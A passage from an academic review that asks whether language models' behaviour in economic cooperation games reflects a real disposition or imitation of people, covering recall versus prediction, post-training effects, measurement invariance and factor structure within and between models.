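The weight w is how much a player values someone else's point relative to one of their own. With Li and Shirado's payoffs, a player with w = 0.4 would contribute to the public good, because 0.4 × 150 = 60 is more than the cost of 50. The same player would keep the points in the prisoner's dilemma, because 0.4 × 200 = 80 is less than 100. Real dispositions are more complicated, since many people also care about equal splits, but the choice still depends on what each player would get from each option. A model imitates when its choice depends instead on what people did, wrote or would do in a similar situation.

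### Three forms of imitation

Imitation could work in at least three ways. In recall, the prompt resembles a published experiment and the model reproduces the known result. In echoing, the model continues a text about sharing as people usually would, and such writing tends to favour generosity. In prediction, the model estimates what a typical person would do in the situation and does that.

These forms have different consequences for a model before and after post-training. A base model has only been trained to predict the next word of a text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant.

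| Explanation | Familiar game | Same game in disguise | New payoffs | Before and after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | close to the published result | match disappears | choice stays near the published result | already present in the base model |
| Echoing | generous if the prompt mentions sharing | depends on the wording | little change | shifts towards the tone that post-training rewards |
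| Prediction | close to the human average | match survives | changes as people's choices change | closest to people in the base model |
| Disposition | any level, human or not | little change | changes with the cost and benefit of helping | any change appears in all the cooperation games |

Prediction is the hardest to tell from a disposition, because both survive disguise and both respond to payoffs.

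### Matches in familiar games

The best-known early match came from *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which compared individual choices by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with individual choices by people. According to the summary in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 passed the test in most games. It failed in the trust game because it was more generous than people and consistently gave something, whereas people often give nothing. It also cooperated more than the median person in the prisoner's dilemma.

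Newer models don't share a human-like level of cooperation, so GPT-4's result is mainly of historical interest. Average cooperation varied widely across the 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, ten cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%. None fell in the 20% to 50% range that the paper takes from human studies.

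Cera Palatsi and colleagues tried to match models to people in more detail. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B the 121 two-person games from the Barcelona fair, which differ in the payoffs to a lone cooperator and a lone defector. Each model played each game 20 times, with no persona and the options called A and B. The researchers compared the models' cooperation rates with people's and with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could earn more by changing only their own choice.

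| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people across the games | Typical gap from people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | | | 0.78 |
| Llama | 40% | 0.89 | 18 points | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 72% | 0.70 | 30 points | 0.60 |
| Qwen | 57% | 0.79 | 25 points | 0.93 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 31 points | |

The typical gap is the square root of the mean squared difference that the paper reports. Llama predicted people's choices better than the equilibrium did, while Qwen played close to the equilibrium.

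The researchers' method helped to produce Llama's match. When they asked for a one-word answer, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern appeared after they asked for long answers, guided the reasoning through set steps and had Qwen discard answers with logical errors. They chose the wording of the steps and the error check to maximise cooperation in the 21 games where a lone cooperator earns at least as much as a lone defector. Cooperating is the sensible choice in those games, but people also cooperate most in them, so the tuning pushed the models towards one feature of the human data.

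The prompts also had to avoid words such as "opponent" and "cooperate", because these words led the models to rely on familiar game-theory scenarios instead of reasoning about the payoffs. This is direct but informal evidence of recall in small models.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues then ran Llama on 320 games that the Barcelona participants had not played, and preregistered a comparison with people. The predictions are specific enough that human data could contradict them. For example, when mutual cooperation pays 10, mutual defection pays 5 and a lone defector gets 20, the equilibrium rate of cooperation is 50% if a lone cooperator gets 15 and 60% if a lone cooperator gets 20. Llama's rule predicts a much larger increase, because Llama cooperates heavily when a lone cooperator earns at least as much as a lone defector and much less otherwise.

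Cera Palatsi and colleagues offer two arguments against memorisation. The first is that the models can't have memorised results for the new games. That is true, but there is no match to explain until people play those games, and a model that predicts typical people could also handle them. The second is that the three models play differently although they trained on similar text. This is weaker evidence, since two models can recall or echo different parts of the same text. The researchers also suggest that Llama may have learned to imitate human behaviour. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models can't simulate people in situations far from their training data. The 320 new games would be a mild test of that claim, because they differ from the old ones only in two numbers.

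### Averages and structure

The correlation of 0.89 is calculated across games, so it shows that Llama cooperates more in the games where people cooperate more. The human cooperative phenotype was found in correlations across players, so the 0.89 is not evidence that Llama has one.

Matching the average in each game puts almost no constraint on how players' choices correlate across games. If 47% of a group cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and 40% contribute in an all-or-nothing public goods game, the correlation between the two games can range from −0.77, when the cooperators and contributors overlap as little as possible, to 0.87, when they overlap as much as possible.

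Testing more games doesn't solve the problem. The human averages in the Barcelona experiment came from groups that followed different rules, such as the optimists and the pessimists. Llama's 20 runs of each game were not linked to its runs of any other game, so its data can't show whether it has anything like these groups. It could match all 121 human averages without having any counterpart to a generous or selfish person.

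A model can also match the human average without any variation. Bin Tareaf ran a public goods game in which people typically contribute about half their points in the first round. Eight of 11 models came within 10 percentage points of that. One of them, Qwen3-14B, contributed half its points in both the first and last rounds, with no measurable difference between runs.

A model that recalled published results would mostly match human averages, because an experiment's best-known result is usually an average. A model that predicted human choices could in principle reproduce the correlations across games, but only if something in the prompt, such as a persona, distinguished one player from another. Otherwise, it predicts the same typical person every time.

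### Disguised games and changed payoffs

Few studies test models on material that could not have been in their training data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review in which only one of 53 studies compared models with people on new scenarios.

Naming an experiment in the prompt can strongly affect a model's behavior. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) adapted classic psychology experiments such as Asch's conformity study, in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer before giving their own. The effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Recall would explain this, but the name may also act as an instruction, since it suggests how a participant is supposed to behave. These were not economic games, but labels also mattered in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's study, where neutral labels reversed which models cooperated most.

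GPT-4 was more stable in an older study, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), which paired it with a programmed player that defected once and then always cooperated. After that defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It almost always stayed unforgiving when the researchers changed the option letters, the unit of payment, the order of the options and the cover story. Recall of a named game can't easily explain this, since the options were labelled with arbitrary letters. But GPT-4 was following an unforgiving strategy in one repeated game, so its stability doesn't show a general tendency to cooperate.

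Changing the payoffs is a stronger test because it can make the familiar answer wrong. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. In the changed version, rejecting an offer gave the responder a guaranteed 40 points out of a possible 100 instead of nothing, so a responder trying to maximize points should reject anything below 40.

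Only one of the 12 models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, adopted the profitable threshold. It was the only model with reasoning training, and it rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. It had no threshold in the ordinary game, and when the payoffs changed it adopted the human threshold instead of the profitable one, which looks like recall. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even when rejecting 10 would have earned it 40 points. This fits neither a disposition nor imitation of people.

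He also changed the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always paid more. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary game, but the changed game gave no reason to. Three of ten models sometimes defected this way in the final round.

Other results fit none of the explanations. Listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and 40 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Bin Tareaf also asked the models separately whether they could name each experiment, and their answers predicted none of the behavioural results. A model may reproduce familiar behaviour without being able to name the experiment, or name the experiment without behaving as people do in it.

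A match with human behavior that persists under new payoffs can also be misleading evidence of a stable trait. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the multiplier, the starting points, and the price and effect of punishment in their public goods game, and Llama 3.1 70B and o1-mini behaved much as before. A player who weighs costs against benefits should respond to a large enough change in the multiplier, so a fixed habit of contributing could also explain the result.

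A dispute about another game shows how hard recall is to prove. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that when groups of models agree on a shared name for something, they may just be recalling the outcome of a well-known coordination experiment. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), whose experiment they had criticised, replied that contamination is a real problem but doesn't explain their findings. Bin Tareaf found that several models agreed immediately when every agent saw the list of names in the same order, which looked like recall. When he gave each agent a different order, the models still agreed, but most took one and a half to two and a half times as long, so the shared order had produced part of the apparent recall.

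### Play over several rounds

Human cooperation usually declines when a game repeats, which is a useful test because a model has to update its play to reproduce the decline. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in 360 combinations of size, temperature, numerical precision, framing and version (base or post-trained). In a ten-round public goods game, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose on average at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round.

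The largest model could nevertheless describe a human-like response. When Teo told it the others' average contribution and asked what it would give, its answer rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from the others, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for people who match others' contributions. It also contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it did not cut its contribution in a final round announced in the prompt. Teo concludes that models retrieve a fixed depth of strategic reasoning based on the type of game, meaning a set number of steps of "what will they do, given what I do", and don't revise it as they play.

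The same idea appears in a number-guessing contest won by whoever guesses closest to two-thirds of the average. People's guesses spread widely around a mean of about 37, while each model's guesses clustered at one or two values. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, which is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100. Teo tested only one model family, and larger models in other studies do defect in the last round, so a fixed depth of reasoning may describe only small models.

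Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers a more general account of the differences:

human choice = textbook solution + δ

model choice = textbook solution

Here δ is the systematic error that people make because they can't work everything out. On this account, models avoid this error because they retrieve the solution from training text. The formula fits reasoning models that contribute nothing to a public good, but it fails for the cooperation games in Teo's own review. In one study he lists, GPT-3.5 cooperated in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma 65% of the time and people 37%, so the model was further from the textbook solution than people. Models are also further from it in the dictator game, where they split money more evenly than people do. Echoing explains this excess generosity better than retrieval of solutions does.

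### Before and after post-training

If models match human behavior by predicting it, base models should match it best. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of experiments with 208,021 people, scoring each model by the probability it gave to people's actual responses. Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The result supports the idea that base models predict people well, but it pools many kinds of experiment, with no separate figure for cooperation games.

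In cooperation games, base models look less like careful predictors of people. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of each of seven model families: the base model, the version trained on example answers, and the version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds and could see the previous 40. The table gives average cooperation in percent as helping becomes less attractive.

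| Game and change in payoffs | Base | After training on examples | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: return to each player per unit falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 60 to 57 | 43 to 34 | 42 to 31 |
| Donation game: others' total gain falls from 2.4 to 1.1 times the cost | 54 to 54 | 16 to 13 | 12 to 9 |
| Volunteer game: cost rises from 12.5% to 87.5% of the benefit | 81 to 70 | 52 to 42 | 46 to 34 |

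The base models cooperated most, but in the donation game their cooperation rate stayed near 54% however much others gained from the help. Under the rule above, helping requires a weight of only 0.42 on others' gains when those gains are 2.4 times the cost, but 0.91 when they are 1.1 times the cost. The constant rate looks more like random choice than concern for others or an accurate prediction of people, whose cooperation depends on payoffs. Post-training made the models less cooperative and, in these games, somewhat more sensitive to costs, though Liu and colleagues had no human players for comparison.

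A language model can strongly favour cooperation before any post-training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tracked which answer Llama 3 8B favoured at each layer as it played a prisoner's dilemma. In the base model, the probability of cooperating rose to about 0.99 and stayed there, while the post-trained version shifted towards defection in its last layer. So the tendency to cooperate came from the pretraining text, and post-training restrained it.

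Teo found the opposite in Qwen2.5, where post-trained models contributed more than base models both at the start of the public goods game and in the later rounds. The studies differ in models, game length and whether players chose an amount or one of two actions, so their results may not contradict each other. Together, they do show that training a model to be a helpful assistant neither always increases cooperation nor always reduces it.

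### The objection from culture

People also learn to cooperate from others. Bin Tareaf notes that most of his human benchmarks come from Western university samples, and that offers and rejections in the ultimatum game vary substantially between societies. If learning a pattern from one's surroundings made it fake, much of human cooperation would be fake too. A defender of model dispositions can therefore argue that training text is a model's culture, and that a structure learned from it is as real as one people learn from parents and neighbours.

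The objection is right about origins, which is why the definition of imitation above doesn't mention them. But people also learn many patterns that they don't follow themselves. An anthropologist can learn to predict how people in another society exchange gifts and still give presents the way people do in their own society. A model could likewise learn from text that people who are generous in one situation are usually generous in others, without following that pattern in its own choices.

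Culture also explains less than the objection requires. A shared culture raises or lowers a group's average by making its members alike, but the cooperative phenotype consists of differences between members. Models train on largely overlapping text, so that text can't by itself explain why one model would be more cooperative than another in every game. Differences in post-training could, and Liu and colleagues found large changes across several games at once. But their games included no dictator game and no punishment, so we can't tell from their results whether those changes follow the human pattern.

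### Telling a copy from a disposition

Imitation currently explains some of the evidence well. Recall accounts for Qwen3-32B's misplaced ultimatum threshold, and prediction fits Llama's play in the Barcelona games. Neither explains the effect of listing options in a different order, or contributions that rise where people's fall. Nor is there much of a structural match between models for imitation to explain. Better tests would put the possible explanations in direct conflict:

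1. Researchers could vary the price of helping. In a disguised dictator game, the partner might receive half a point, one point or three points for each point given. The price at which a model starts to give is an estimate of w, which should then predict when the same model cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with unfamiliar payoffs. Recall and echoing predict no such link.
2. Researchers could ask a model, in separate conversations, to choose and to forecast what most people would choose. If it imitates by prediction, its choices should equal its forecasts, even when both are wrong about people. A model that gives more than it expects of others in game after game is following something else.
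3. Someone could train copies of a small base model on text with invented results, for example that people in dictator games give 80%. Recall predicts a change in the dictator game and little change elsewhere.
4. A base model could read a real person's dictator decision and then estimate the chance that the same person contributes to a public good. If the estimates rise with the gift by about as much as human correlations imply, the model has learned the cooperative phenotype as a fact about people. Comparing this with the model's own choices would show whether it also plays that way.

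Any of these tests should use several descriptions of each game. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a design for seven one-shot games, including the dictator, public goods, trust and ultimatum games. It fits one statistical predictor to a model's choices under some descriptions and another to its choices under a new description, then compares how well the two predict further choices under the new description. If they do about equally well, the model's behaviour carries over to the new wording.

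## Whether the scores measure the same thing in people and models

Even if a model's choices were consistent across games and wordings, comparing models with people would still require that a given score reflect the same amount of the same trait in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and they test for it when they use a questionnaire in a new population.

### The measurement model

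The test starts from an equation for how a player's trait produces a score in one game:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the average score of players whose trait is zero. The loading is how many points the score rises for each extra unit of the trait, unlike the standardised loadings in earlier sections, which are correlations. The error covers everything else, including chance and reactions specific to that game.

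Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this equation with the psychometrician William Meredith's definition of invariance. A test is invariant if players with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. A person and a model that are equally generous should then be equally likely to give nothing, half or everything. Researchers usually check for invariance in increasingly strict steps.

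| Level | What must be equal in people and models | What it allows researchers to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern (configural invariance) | which games load on which factor | which games belong together |
| Same loadings (metric invariance) | the pattern and the size of each loading | how strongly the trait relates to other behaviour |
| Same intercepts (scalar invariance) | the pattern, the loadings and each intercept | average amounts of the trait |

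According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of European survey data, equal loadings mean that a one-unit increase in the trait has the same meaning in each group. Lin holds that comparisons of scores between people and models are uninterpretable until researchers show that the intercepts are equal. For answers in ordered categories, researchers need equal thresholds instead. In a game with two choices, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is the level of the trait at which a player switches from keeping to giving.

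People and models can give the same amount even if they differ in the underlying trait. Suppose that people's dictator gifts follow 10 + 0.4 × trait and models' gifts follow 28 + 0.1 × trait. A person with a trait level of 50 and a model with a level of 20 would both give 30 points, although the model has less than half as much of the trait. Matches can also be accidental, since a model that always chose half would send the same amount as the typical human trustor.

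Correlations can also mislead, because they can differ between people and models even when the loadings are equal. Suppose each unit of the trait adds one point in each of two games (a loading of one) for both people and models, and the trait has a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. If the error in a person's single decision has a standard deviation of 25, the two games correlate at 400 / (400 + 625) = 0.39 in people. If averaging over many runs reduces the models' error to 10, the games correlate at 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.80 in models. A structural match, which concerns correlations, is therefore a different condition from equal loadings.

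### What a kept point is worth

A person who keeps 70 of 100 points in a paid dictator game can spend the money afterwards, but a model can't buy anything with its points, and its partner usually doesn't exist. The trait is about giving something up, and it is doubtful that a model does so in this game.

A player who helps whenever w × (others' gain) exceeds the cost would give everything away if the cost were zero and w were positive. The models that answered directly in Li and Shirado's study gave between 41 and 50 points, so they didn't treat the points they kept as worthless. They may have acted as if the points had value, or followed a rule about fair splits.

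Any part of the measurement equation could differ between people and models. If keeping points matters less to models, their intercept will be higher, and they will give more than people with the same concern for others. If models differ from one another mainly in how seriously they take the imaginary stakes, the scores will measure that instead of concern for others, so the factor will be a different trait than in people.

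Many of the students on the MobLab platform weren't playing for real money either, and punishing was free in the Norwegian study. But those people knew what money could buy, and a model has no comparable background when it gives away points. A better comparison would let the points buy something the model needs for an assigned task, such as extra attempts at a problem. If giving fell sharply, the ordinary game would be a poor measure of what the model gives up for others. If giving stayed the same, the model might be very generous or might not care about the task, and the researcher would need another experiment to tell which.

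### Human questionnaires given to models

Nobody appears to have tested measurement invariance between people and models on economic games. The existing tests use questionnaires, in which a model rates statements about itself. Unlike a player in a game, the model gives nothing up and affects nobody, so the results can't show how a battery of games would perform. They do show what can go wrong when researchers use human instruments on models.

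*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 people in the UK with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. All answered a 60-item questionnaire that measures six personality traits and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait scale had too little in common to analyse.

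On the personality questionnaire, the six-trait model fitted the human data only moderately well. The six-trait model gave impossible estimates for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with correlations above 1, and no solution for GPT-4. When the researchers let the data determine the factors, each language model had one factor made up almost entirely of reverse-scored items, in which agreement counts against the trait. The researchers couldn't run an invariance test because it requires the expected pattern in each group.

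The average scores gave no sign of this. GPT-4's honesty score correlated at −0.22 to −0.24 with the dark traits, the same direction as in people, where the correlations ran from −0.33 to −0.57. Researchers who checked only these correlations could have taken them as evidence that the questionnaires worked.

The missing factors are weaker evidence than they look because each row of data was another run of the same model. The human pattern would probably be absent even if GPT-4 had a stable personality. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that factor analysis can't recover the structure if a model resembles one individual instead of a population.

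Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using 100 personas as rows. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item test of the Big Five personality traits, and none of the models reproduced the five human factors. Reliability, which measures how well the items of a scale agree, was still between 0.70 and 0.96, which usually counts as acceptable or better. The personas were short descriptions of things like diet, hobbies and jobs, and some of the structure may be missing because they said little about personality.

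The same study found that the models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which could matter more for games. The study measured this tendency as the gap between scores on positively and negatively worded items on a five-point scale. The gap was close to zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

Most cooperation games have no reverse-scored version, because giving more points always counts as more cooperative. Games in which players take from a shared pool can serve as reverse-scored items, since the smaller number is the cooperative one. In Kumar and colleagues' data, some small models chose large numbers almost everywhere, which is like agreeing with opposite statements on a questionnaire.

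Zhang and Ma (2026) ran the most complete invariance test in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. They had four models simulate real people from varying amounts of personal information, then compared the simulated and real answers to Big Five items. They grouped the items into clusters by how strongly the answers were related. In one dataset, Gemma 4 31B reproduced the five human clusters however much information it had, while the other three models did so only some of the time. The loadings, which measure how strongly each item is tied to its cluster, were never all equal between people and simulations. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, often higher in the simulations, which fits the exaggerated correlations in other simulated surveys.

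Zhang and Ma also used part of the human data to correct the simulations' average answer to each item. This removed most of the difference in average trait scores but hardly improved the match between individual people and their simulations. Researchers can therefore make the average scores match without making the scores much better at showing who has more of a trait.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls it "both trivial and irrelevant" to judge simulated personalities by invariance tests, because human populations often fail them too. That is right about human populations. The human responses in Peereboom and colleagues' study scored 0.75 on a fit index where 0.95 is the usual standard, and those in Zhang and Ma's second dataset did not form five clean clusters. A failed test alone is therefore weak evidence that models differ from people. But the British sample still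 had a recognisable version of the expected pattern, and the GPT models did not. A fairer test than perfect equality is whether models differ from people more than two human samples differ from each other.

### Strong factors with a different meaning

Models can also show a clear pattern that differs from the human one. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item per conversation. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a principal components analysis with models as rows. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%.

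If all 45 questionnaires contributed equally to that component, they would correlate with each other at about 0.46 once their signs were aligned. The cooperative decisions in the 2014 study of people correlated at 0.41. Judged only by the strength of these correlations, the questionnaire component would look like a better general factor than the cooperative phenotype.

To find out what the component measured, the researchers asked the models to answer again as a typical human and identified the items on which the models then disagreed less. A score built from a model's ordinary answers to those items correlated at 0.86 with the component. Human raters also judged about 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, tended to correlate positively with the component, and items describing socially desirable qualities tended to correlate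 negatively. The component therefore partly reflects how readily a model attributes experiences to itself and how far it avoids describing itself favorably.

That interpretation is incomplete, since the raters' six judgements explained 22.1% of the variation between items. The method may also have made the component stronger. Each questionnaire's score came from the main dimension on which the models' own answers differed, so the scoring would have repeatedly favoured a response habit that affected many questionnaires. Even so, the questionnaires cover subjects as different as empathy, anxiety and the need for order, and no single human trait plausibly explains them all.

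Such results may arise because human questionnaires cover the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the analysis weighted the runs so that each model counted once. It found five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Their reliability was at least 0.93, and they were almost unchanged when he split the runs in half.

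He then compared these self-descriptions with what the models did. The models answered 20 ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses. Self-reports correlated with those ratings at only 0.09 on average (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The human ratings were informative, because they correlated at 0.51 with ratings by a panel of language models. Guardedness was one of the traits where self-reports and human ratings most clearly failed to match. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

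Cooperation games record a choice instead of a self-description, so they may be a better measure than questionnaires. But when no money changes hands, "I give 50 points" is close to a statement about what the model would do. The correlations are also low in people, with the general factor in the Miami bifactor study correlating at only about 0.1 to 0.2 with other measures of the same people. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.55, so a study of that size could hardly distinguish a correlation as weak as the human one from zero.

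A study of games could pass the same internal checks as these two studies, with a large first component, high reliability and stable loadings, even if its factor reflected a general habit of answering. Identifying the factor requires evidence from outside the battery. Within the battery, the most useful evidence is whether the factor is unrelated to punishment decisions, because a general habit of answering would probably affect those too.

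### Differences between units and structure inside them

Even when a factor has the right meaning, it may not exist in any individual. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, give the example of saying that Einstein did well on a test because of his intelligence. In an ordinary factor model, this means only that if the testers had drawn a less intelligent person, they would have expected a lower score. It doesn't describe a cause at work in Einstein, because his own position on the factor is constant in the model and so can't vary with his answers.

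They also describe simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues in which each individual had a different factor structure, some with one factor and others with two or more. An analysis across individuals at one point in time found that one or two factors fitted extremely well, even though most individuals had some other structure. Molenaar and Campbell (2009) conclude in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that results from comparing people apply to a single person only if every person follows the same statistical model and the model's properties do not change over time.

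Real data often violate these conditions. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes work in which people who reported more fear also avoided more situations. When the researchers followed individuals over time, the correlation between fear and avoidance varied widely from person to person and was negative for a few. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports a similar difference for people who did cognitive tasks over about half a year.

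A factor across 25 language models would describe how those models differ. One model might give because it works out the joint payoff, another because it splits everything evenly, and a third because it recalls a published result. If these habits happened to rank the models similarly in each game, a general factor would appear, although nothing inside the models would correspond to it. Conversely, a factor across models can be real even if scores are uncorrelated across separate runs of each model. Borsboom and colleagues expect this for very stable traits, because repeated measurements of one person then differ only by error.

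Test theory defines a person's probability of giving a certain answer by imagining that the person takes the test many times and is brainwashed in between. Nobody can do this to people, so Borsboom and colleagues note that it can't be used to test whether a factor model that holds between people also holds within each person. They recommend analysing repeated measurements of single people instead. A model can take the test repeatedly without remembering earlier runs, because each run can start in a fresh context. Runs under identical conditions are independent, so the researcher would also have to vary something within the model, such as the surrounding task, to see whether its decisions vary together. One model could make all eight decisions in each of 50 contexts, and each context would be one row of data. If the contexts that raise dictator giving also raise public goods contributions,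 that model has a cooperation factor of its own.

When researchers steered a model towards generosity, the minimum offer it would accept in the ultimatum game rose, whereas generosity and punishment are nearly unrelated across people. This difference isn't strong evidence against a shared disposition, because the human result doesn't show what would happen if one person became more generous, so the findings are compatible. The steering result is, however, evidence against the idea that the model's internal representation is specifically about helping.

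Researchers disagree about whether a factor that doesn't operate inside individuals can be a cause. Weinberger argued in 2015 that any such cause must act within a person. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), replied that Weinberger's argument makes clear the strong assumptions that the statistical models rely on. Researchers can investigate those assumptions in language models. Reasoning is a promising case, because models that reason at length contributed less to public goods than models that don't, and GPT-4o also contributed less when it wrote out more steps. Reasoning therefore seems to affect contributions both between models and within one. To confirm this for a cooperation factor, researchers would have to show that extra steps also lower GPT-4o's dictator giving and its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

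### Splitting the variance in games

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, offer a template for measuring how much of the variation belongs to each source. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on scales such as emotional tone and concreteness, five times each. The researchers split every rating into parts:

rating = average + word effect + model effect + (model × word) effect + noise

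The word effect, the part of the rating on which the models agree, accounted for 32.1% of the variance. The model effect is a constant shift, as when one model rates everything higher. The combined effect, a model's particular reaction to a particular word, accounted for 16.9% on average, from 4.8% for emotional tone to 34.0% for associations with gender. These reactions were consistent, in that a model's deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from other models' deviations.

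In a study of games, each version of a game would take the place of a word, and the model effect would have a different meaning. Kriegmair and Wulff treat this effect as response bias, because a model's tendency to rate every word higher gives no information about the words. In games, however, a constant shift towards giving is what a cooperative disposition would look like. Adding punishment decisions, and games in which cooperating means taking less, would help separate the disposition from the bias.

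We can estimate this split roughly from existing data. If each game's scores have a variance of 1, the variance of the unit effect (the person or model effect) equals the average correlation between the games. The rest of the variance comes from particular reactions and noise. The table uses the 2014 human correlations, treating those between cooperation and punishment as zero, and the correlations across Li and Shirado's ten models.

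| Units | Unit effect, cooperation games only | Unit effect, punishing decisions added |
|---|---|---|
| 576 people | 41% | 15% |
| 10 models | 69% | 37% |

People played each game once, so the variation left over in their scores includes a lot of noise. The models' scores average 100 runs, so nearly all of the 31% left over in their cooperation games comes from how particular models react to particular games. DeepSeek-V3, for example, splits evenly as a dictator but defects elsewhere. Adding the punishing decisions cuts the unit effect by almost two-thirds in people but by less than half in the models. This would be expected if some models tended to choose Option A, which was always the cooperative or punishing choice, but ten related models are too few to establish that.

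A proper study would have every model play every version of every game against the same partners. If it also used several wordings of each game, it could separate a model's reaction to the game from its reaction to the wording.

### Comparing loadings without a common cause

One could reply that comparing people and models doesn't require a trait. Loadings can be read as weights that summarise a table of correlations, and two such summaries can be compared whatever produced them. Borsboom and colleagues allow for this reading by distinguishing factors that cause the scores from composites, such as socioeconomic status, that are built from the scores.

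A standard measure for such comparisons is Tucker's congruence coefficient, which Contreras used to check that his factors replicated. If a and b are a game's loadings in the two groups, it is:

φ = Σ(a × b) / √(Σa² × Σb²)

The congruence coefficient is 1 when the loadings are proportional, and Contreras treats factors with a coefficient of 0.95 or more as equivalent. As a human benchmark, the two German samples that made 12 decisions have a congruence of 0.98 for their cooperation factors and 0.96 for their punishment factors, although individual loadings differ.

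The congruence coefficient can be very lenient. Suppose a response habit unrelated to helping raised all eight cooperative decisions in that battery equally. Its loadings would have a congruence of 0.99 with the human cooperation factor. If the comparison also included the four punishing decisions, and the habit affected them just as much, the congruence would drop to 0.81. The near-zero loadings for punishment therefore distinguish the human factor, and a comparison that leaves them out will almost always find a match. The coefficient also ignores the overall size of the loadings, so a factor with loadings near 1 could count as equivalent to a human factor with loadings near 0.5.

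A congruence of 0.95 or more over the full battery would show that the games load on the factor in about the same proportions for models as for people, so the games that best represent the factor in people would also represent it best in models. It would not show that the pattern has the same cause in both, that a model with a person's score is as cooperative as that person, or that the factor operates within any one model. If the scores are interpreted without assuming an underlying trait, a model's cooperation score is a weighted total of its choices and can't explain why the model made them. Nor could the score be wrong as an estimate, since Borsboom and colleagues argue that an estimate can be wrong only if there is something to estimate.
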